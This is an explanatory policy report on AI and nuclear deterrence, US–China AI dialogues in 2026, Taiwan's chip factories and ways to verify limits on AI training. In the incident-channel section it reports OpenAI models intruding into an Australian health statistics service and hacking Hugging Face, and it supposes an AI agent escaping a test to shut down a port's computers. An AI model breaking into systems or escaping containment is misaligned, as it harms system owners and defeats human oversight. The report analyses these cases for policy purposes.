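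**Command systems.** AI could help hackers cut the links between leaders and their nuclear forces. Fearon proposes keeping the most important computers off outside networks and backing up encrypted radio links with printed tables of codes. Isolating computers doesn't fully protect them, since Stuxnet reached Iranian computers that had no internet connection. But cutting communications only delays retaliation unless the attacker also destroys the weapons. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister with orders to follow if the government no longer exists.

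Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers, although he suspects that nuclear weapons would then be far from the biggest problem. He objects more generally that people can't usefully discuss policy if they may imagine a superintelligence with any ability at all. Rendall and colleagues reply that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

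Fearon's argument is more convincing for AI that resembles today's systems than for superintelligence. Even then, the defender needs time, because a missile submarine takes years to build and AI might improve much faster. The attacker has a similar problem, since sensors and interceptors must also be manufactured. The defender can arrange decoys and new patrol routes relatively quickly.

### Why fear could be enough

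A government acts on what it believes about its rival's AI, so fear of a disarming strike could cause a war even if such a strike were technically impossible. Two other contributors to the collection, Karl Mueller of RAND and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, warn that a state might attack because it thought its rival would soon be able to carry out such a strike.

Suppose that in a crisis a country would lose 100 if its rival struck first, 80 if it struck first itself, and nothing if neither struck. It should strike only if it thinks the rival is more than 80% likely to attack. If its generals come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that AI would let them destroy most of the rival's weapons, they might put the loss from striking first at 40, and the threshold would fall to 40%. The rival can work this out, which gives it a reason to strike sooner as well.

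Fearon thinks a planned nuclear attack out of the blue is unlikely, and worries more about this kind of mutual fear in a crisis or at the start of a war. Governments can also act early in less drastic ways, by building more warheads, keeping missiles ready to fire, or planning to launch as soon as sensors report an attack. These steps make a second strike more secure, but the last two leave less time to discover a false alarm.

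### Wars that start from uncertainty

War is expensive, so two governments that agreed about how it would end should both prefer a deal. In a 1995 article that Rendall and colleagues draw on, Fearon explained why governments might still fail to reach one. Suppose countries A and B dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both think A has a 60% chance of winning, A expects 50 from fighting and B expects 30, so any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war. But if each thinks its own chance is 65%, each expects 55 from fighting, and no division of the 100 gives both that much.

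This kind of disagreement is more likely with AI because nobody knows how to measure a country's strength in it. American officials can point to their lead in computing power, while Chinese officials can point to models only months behind. Governments also can't easily prove their strength. If a state demonstrates a secret way into its rival's networks, the rival will soon fix the vulnerability. Rendall and colleagues add that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces.

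Wars can also start when both sides agree about the balance of power but expect it to change. Suppose A and B are disputing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by going to war. A has a 60% chance of winning today but only a 30% chance in two years. A can expect 50 from fighting now. In two years B could expect 60 from fighting, so it would offer A at most 40. B could promise a better deal today, but A has no way to hold B to the promise once B is stronger, so A may choose to fight now. An intelligence explosion would be an extreme case of such a shift in power.

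Nuclear weapons normally prevent both kinds of war by making them too destructive. If each side lost 60 by fighting in these examples, neither the disagreement nor the shift would make war worthwhile. The danger is greatest when leaders think that a war would stay limited, or that AI would protect them from retaliation.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks AI could make crises safer. Governments often stumble into crises by misreading each other's signals, and an advanced AI could forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or how sanctions would affect its economy. Kreps proposes that governments and companies build separate simulators with shared rules for testing them, so that rivals could compare forecasts without revealing their secrets. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when nobody is sure what anyone else has. The crises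 over Berlin, Korea and Cuba came in a similar period of the nuclear age. A faster, more open path to AGI might therefore be safer than a slow, secretive one.

Speed alone would not be enough, because Kreps also assumes that each government can see roughly how capable the other's systems are. Kreps acknowledges that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may be at a disadvantage. Brundage argues in the same collection that fast competition leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. A simulator could also mislead both governments in the same way, or help one of them plan an attack by predicting how the other would react. Kreps's proposal would be most useful between governments that already share some information, but the United States and China share very little about their most advanced AI.

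AI may make the United States and China somewhat more cautious even if they don't cooperate. Fearon points out that generals who suspect hackers have broken into their systems will have less confidence in any complicated operation. If both sides feel this way, each has a reason not to start a war.

### Taiwan

Taiwan is the hardest case because it makes most of the world's best AI chips and is at the center of a dispute much older than modern AI. Beijing has not ruled out taking Taiwan by force. The United States has no treaty obligation to defend the island, but it sells Taiwan weapons and might fight for it.

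Some people argue that Taiwan's chip factories, its "silicon shield", restrain both China and the United States. The factories need foreign machines, chemicals and engineers, and Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so a blockade could stop production even without an attack on the plants. China would lose chips for its phones, cars and factories, and could not simply capture the plants and run them. American companies would lose the source of most of their new AI chips.

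This shield protects Taiwan less as China comes to depend on the island's chips less than the United States does. Export controls already prevent Chinese companies from buying the best chips made in Taiwan, so in AI China has less to lose from a war. Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's, but a blockade could stop most of Nvidia's production and leave Huawei's running. The chips already in American data centers would keep working, so the American lead would shrink gradually. New factories in Arizona would reduce the harm to the United States but could also give Washington less reason to defend Taiwan.

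Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war. If American leaders thought AI would determine the balance of power, they would see the loss of Taiwan's chip factories as a strategic defeat, and Chinese leaders might see a blockade as a way to slow American AI.

The effect of an American lead on Beijing's timing depends on how China's leaders expect the lead to change. If they expected it to grow into a decisive advantage, they would be in A's position in the example above, with a reason to act before it did. They could wait if they expected Chinese chips to catch up. A lead that had already improved American weapons might deter them. Fearon guesses that AI will favor defenders overall, because attackers have to expose themselves to take territory, and an invasion fleet would have to cross about 130 kilometers of sea to reach Taiwan.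 He also warns that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in a war if China got it first. The most dangerous lead might therefore be one that China's leaders expect to become decisive within a few years but that has not yet strengthened the forces around Taiwan.

No public evidence shows that AI has changed Beijing's plans for Taiwan. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), when the two met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Xi told Trump that the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump said that the United States did not support Taiwan's independence.

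### Who decides to fire

In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that it was a false alarm and was right. Many governments now say that a person must always make the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the United States and China have written down very little about this together:

| Statement | What it covers | What is in writing |
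|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | A sentence both governments published, with no treaty or inspections |
| Xi to Trump, November 2026 | AI in general | Xi's remark in the Chinese account of the meeting |
| Trump and Xi, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it, November 2026 | Military decisions that use AI | No published joint text |

Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*. Russia made a similar statement on its own in 2026. According to the reference article *Nuclear command and control*, an American defense official told The Washington Post in February of that year that the Pentagon still required a human in the loop.

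Bessent described the newer and broader understanding in a television interview the day after the Shenzhen meeting. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" ("SI" is the administration's term for AI). He also put it more narrowly in the same interview, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The narrower version might allow a drone to pick its own target in a small skirmish, which the broader one would rule out.

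Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Its account does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Bessent's account may be accurate, but for now it is other governments' only source for what China accepted.

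Even a signed agreement would have to define human involvement. A system with a human "in the loop" usually waits for a person's approval, while one with a human "on the loop" acts unless a person stops it. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that states still lack a shared understanding of these terms. Approval can also become a formality. An officer who has to approve 600 AI-proposed targets in a ten-hour shift, for example, has an average of one minute for each.

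A president could make the final decision to launch but rely on an AI system for the warning, the assessment and the list of options. The Arms Control Association calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient" in *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*. A government might also weaken human control if it feared that an attack would cut its communications and prevent it from striking back. It would then have a reason to let machines order the retaliation, or at least prepare it. The Soviet Union built a system known as "Dead Hand" for this situation, although it reportedly still needed people to launch the missiles.

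Trump and Xi also met Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen on November 19. The three leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) of their declaration. They set no date for the dialogue and made no commitments to reduce their arsenals, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. The declaration does not mention AI. It also does not mention Taiwan, as Croucher (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*.

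The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, New START, expired in February 2026. China has resisted joining a new one because the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads, according to AP. If any of the three feared that AI threatened its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, it could respond by adding warheads, with no treaty limiting how many.

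## Talks between Washington and Beijing, and how an agreement could be checked

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither has accepted a limit on what it may build. Any such limit would need a way to catch cheating, and it is much easier to check large data centers than software.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of the technology, and the Chinese protested American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and never held a second round, though Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons six months later.

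Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Beijing in May 2026. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported in July that officials planned to meet before Xi's autumn visit to Washington. On September 20 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, mainly to discuss trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in its last sentence. China's commerce ministry described the AI discussion as the first under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and security officials had led the earlier Geneva talks. Including AI in trade talks gives officials regular occasions to discuss it, but also makes it easier to give up safety measures in exchange for concessions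 on tariffs or chips.

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Bessent proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The presidents adopted the idea in Washington later that week. Each government published its own version of the agreement, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

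| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

According to Berkowitz, the White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (SI), but the Chinese text keeps "AI". The difference is harmless while the two sides are only talking, but it could do a lot of harm in a treaty. A ban on "SI" would cover ordinary chatbots as the White House uses the term, but only far more powerful systems under the term's older meaning.

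China's foreign ministry said the Chinese and US militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech on November 10. The dialogue aims to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping people in charge of them. China's public summary of the September agreement listed neither subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

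Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that lasted about an hour. The "minimum guardrails" that some headlines announced come from an interview Trump gave to NBC that day. He thought it was good to have at least minimum guardrails but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026). *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account records Trump calling for cooperation but describes no specific safety mechanism. The phrase is therefore Trump's description of a conversation, and no rules are known to have come from it. Bessent's report of an understanding on military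 AI has the same weakness.

It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a separate date for it, and by early December neither appears to have announced that a separate session had been held. The governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange, since Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue.

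### An alert channel without rules

The two governments have not said who will staff the incident channel, what counts as an incident or what should happen after an alert. There is no public sign that either has used it.

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show why the threshold for reporting matters. An OpenAI model entered closed parts of an Australian government health statistics service during a test, and OpenAI's models also hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Neither incident was an attack on China, so Washington would have had nothing to report if the channel covered only harm to the other country, even though a model that breaks into an Australian system could also break into a Chinese one. A channel that covered every unauthorized intrusion would require each government to tell its main rival about embarrassing failures at its own companies.

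Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to EconoTimes, that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down an American port's computers. A quick call from Beijing might prevent retaliation. But the company might not know for days that its agent was responsible, and American officials might suspect that Beijing was passing off a deliberate attack as an accident. The call would help more if Beijing also supplied technical records, which it might not want to share.

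For a hotline to work, both sides need to expect that somebody with authority will answer. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow opened a hotline in 1963, agreed in 1971 to notify each other of certain nuclear accidents, and agreed in 1987 to set up centers staffed day and night. American officials have had less success with China. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary.

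### What each side wants

Trump opposes global rules for AI because they could hold back a useful technology and the country that leads in it. Two days before the September summit, he told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and he later posted "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. In Shenzhen, he also said that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. The administration's position, then, is that American law and direct deals between governments can handle the dangers. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC that the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

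Xi asks for coordination on safety and for AI to remain under human control. Beijing also wants the United Nations to be the main forum for global rules, alongside its dialogue with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The case for this is that AI accidents cross borders and that countries without frontier companies deserve a say in how others manage the risk. Both positions also suit China, because a country that is behind loses less if everyone slows down, and Beijing has more support in the United Nations than in a group of rich democracies. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July, has 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy, Roytburg notes.

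Trump has claimed that China shares the American preference for leaving AI unregulated. Xi contradicted this within hours in September, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the same contrast in Shenzhen. The two governments differ less in practice than in their speeches. Washington proposed the alert channel while condemning global rules, and Beijing has not publicly offered to let anyone inspect its laboratories.

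### Five ways to check a limit

A government could try to detect a forbidden AI project in several ways, and each has gaps that another might cover.

| Method | What it can show | How a cheat might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How much compute each owner has | Old, smuggled or secretly made chips |
| Inspecting data centers | Whether the chips and cables match what the owner declared | An undeclared site, or forbidden training that looks like permitted work |
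| Signals from the hardware | Where a chip is and how much data it exchanges | Tampering, or older chips without these features |
| Electricity and heat | Large hidden sites, and the most chips a site could be running | Small sites, private generators, a location beside a factory |
| Whistleblowers | Secret research and what a project is for | Small, closely watched teams |

Very few factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and later check where a random sample of them are. Suppose an owner has 100,000 registered chips and has secretly moved 1,000 of them. An inspector who looks for 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the owner has moved only 100, the inspector would have to look for nearly 3,000 to have the same chance.

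This works only for chips on the register. The middle estimate is that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024 alone. If these were all Nvidia H100s in one place, doing useful work at 20% of their top 8-bit speed, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about three weeks. An agreement would therefore need a way to deal with chips that neither government can account for.

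A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. Light travels 300 kilometers in a thousandth of a second, so if a chip replies to a computer in Singapore within that time, it can be at most 150 kilometers away, since the signal has to go there and back, and it cannot be in China. A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, because networks also cause delays. The chip also needs a secret code that its owner can't copy, so that another device can't answer in its place.

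Inspectors could also limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. A data center with slow links can still run models for users but can't easily train a large one. Researchers are finding ways to train over slower links, though, so the limit would have to fall over time.

In a 2023 paper, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed checking the training itself. Chips would occasionally save a short fingerprint of the model's parameters. The developer would later hand over a record of the training, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen parts to see whether they got the same fingerprints. This could expose a false record without repeating the whole run, but it can't reveal training on chips that save no fingerprints.

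Inspectors can count cabinets, trace cables and compare both with the owner's declaration. The owner's main worry is that inspectors might steal model weights or learn trade secrets. A sealed computer, built and examined by both sides, might address this by reading the confidential records and reporting only whether they comply. From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and international experts worked on a similar device for nuclear warheads, meant to confirm that a container held weapon material without revealing the design. No treaty used it. The AI version would be harder to trust because the sealed computer could contain hidden software.

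**Whistleblowers.** Staff may be outsiders' only source of evidence about a new algorithm or a secret plan. If each person on a project had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independent of the others, the chance that somebody would report it that year would be 99% for a project of 500 people but only 39% for a project of 50. In reality the chances are not independent, because a government that frightens one employee also deters the others. An agreement could require both countries to protect people who report violations to an international body. That promise would be hard to believe in China, where giving technical secrets to foreigners can lead to a long prison sentence, and American employees on a classified project would also risk prosecution.

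### What a 100 MW site gives away

Suppose a data center draws a steady 100 MW. The grid operator can read this from a meter, and a foreign government could estimate it from the cooling equipment in satellite images. With the same cooling overhead as in the earlier 1 GW example, the site could run about 26,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips or 53,000 of Huawei's 950DTs.

An observer who knows the most efficient chip the site might contain can therefore use the power reading to estimate the most computing the site can do. The actual amount could be much lower. With Rubin chips, the site could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days, but with 950DTs it would need nearly four months.

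The power reading doesn't show what the chips are working on. Changes during the day give some clues, because people use chatbots more when they are awake, while a training run continues all night. Power can also drop suddenly when thousands of training chips pause together to save a copy of the model. But batteries can hide the drops, and an operator can run meaningless calculations when demand is low. Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because a model practicing tasks does much the same work as one answering customers.

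Finding a secret site of this size could also be difficult. It would use less than 0.01% of China's electricity, and a steelworks can draw as much. Thermal cameras on satellites can spot unexpected heat, but heat from a site beside a steelworks would not look unusual. A hidden 1 GW campus is much less plausible, because it would need large power lines or its own power station.

Power monitoring is more useful for checking a high limit on training runs than a low one. If an agreement banned runs above 10^26 operations, a run at the site in this example would take 12 days to exceed the limit. If the limit were 10^24, it would take three hours. A single cabinet of Rubin chips could exceed the lower limit in about 46 days while drawing around 270 kilowatts, roughly as much as a large supermarket. Nobody could find that cabinet from its electricity use, so checking a limit that low depends on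 knowing where the chips are.

### Why missiles were easier to count

Nuclear negotiators mostly limited what each side could observe. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of missile launchers each had, because satellites could photograph silos and submarines under construction. They did not limit warheads, which are small enough to hide in a warehouse. They also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

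Later treaties between Washington and Moscow added on-site inspections. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors watched the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles, and each country stationed monitors outside one of the other's missile plants. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Both sides could accept some uncertainty because a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance between two countries with thousands of warheads.

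For verification, large AI campuses are reasonably comparable to missile silos, but AI research is more like biological weapons research. The 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons included no inspections, partly because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look like one that makes weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded a program that employed tens of thousands of people. A team looking for better AI training methods needs far fewer people, and its results might fit in a ten-page document.

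Better methods also weaken a fixed limit on compute. At the rate Epoch AI estimated, a limit left unchanged for two years would end up allowing models that would have needed eight times the compute at the start. Governments could keep lowering the limit, which would bring more and more ordinary business under inspection. They could instead restrict research into better methods, which would solve the problem in principle but would be the hardest part of an agreement to check.

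Inspectors would also provide less warning if a country left an AI agreement than if it left a nuclear one. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb. If a country left an AI agreement while it still had a 1 GW site of Rubin chips running, it could finish a frontier-sized training run in 30 hours. To give more warning, the agreement would have to keep chips switched off, disconnected from one another or in a third country.

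### Proposals for a joint limit

The best-known proposals differ in how much they would forbid and how much checking they would need.

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines. One is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed the statement. Such a red line addresses the danger directly, but inspectors would need to test models inside companies to know whether anyone had crossed it.

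In October 2025, a public statement organized by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Yao and Bengio signed this statement too, which does not include a method of enforcement.

Researchers at MIRI supplied one the following month in a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a twelfth of what the model with 100 billion parameters needed. Countries would have to monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, or about two Rubin chips in 8-bit arithmetic. The draft would also restrict research that could bring superintelligence closer. It addresses both better methods and hidden chips, but would require the most intrusive inspections anyone has proposed for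 a civilian technology.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested to the UN Security Council a more gradual approach. According to Roytburg, Amodei would start with small promises that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify one another's commitments, and later a worldwide alert system. The first step would probably be easy to agree on because neither government wants such weapons to spread. But it would not limit superintelligence, and a company could keep training larger models while diplomats negotiated the second step.

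### Reasons to refuse, and to cheat

The strongest American reason to refuse a joint limit is that the United States has more to give up. In Epoch AI's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, those in the United States had about five times as much computing power as those in China. An equal limit on training would make much of that advantage useless. American officials also doubt that they could detect cheating in a country without a free press, while journalists, courts and Congress would make it harder for Washington to cheat in return. Even companies that favor slowing down share part of this worry. Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic in September but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

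China's leaders, by contrast, object that a freeze on chips at today's levels would make the American lead permanent, and that a register of every chip would show Washington which ones to cut off next. Beijing already distrusts hardware checks. In July 2025 it summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip contained hidden features for tracking it or shutting it down. The United States also tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. An equal limit on training runs would disadvantage China less than a freeze on chips, so Beijing might accept the limit and refuse the freeze, but the limit would be hard to check without a similar control on chips.

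Sarah Kreps, a Cornell political scientist quoted by ABC News, says the common danger has not led to more cooperation because both countries, though they want to avoid a catastrophe, have also "professed the value of AI for global competition".

Either government could also sign an agreement and then cheat. An American agency might start a small classified project as a precaution in case China cheated. Chinese officials might do the same for the same reason, using smuggled chips that appear on no register. The people running each project would see it as defensive, but the discovery of either could end the agreement.

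Imperfect inspections can prevent this if they make each side confident enough that the other is complying. In the earlier two-country game, the more a country feared losing control, the less confidence it needed. A government that sees little risk would demand nearly flawless inspections, and might still prefer to race. So presidents who disagree about the danger will also disagree about how much checking is enough.
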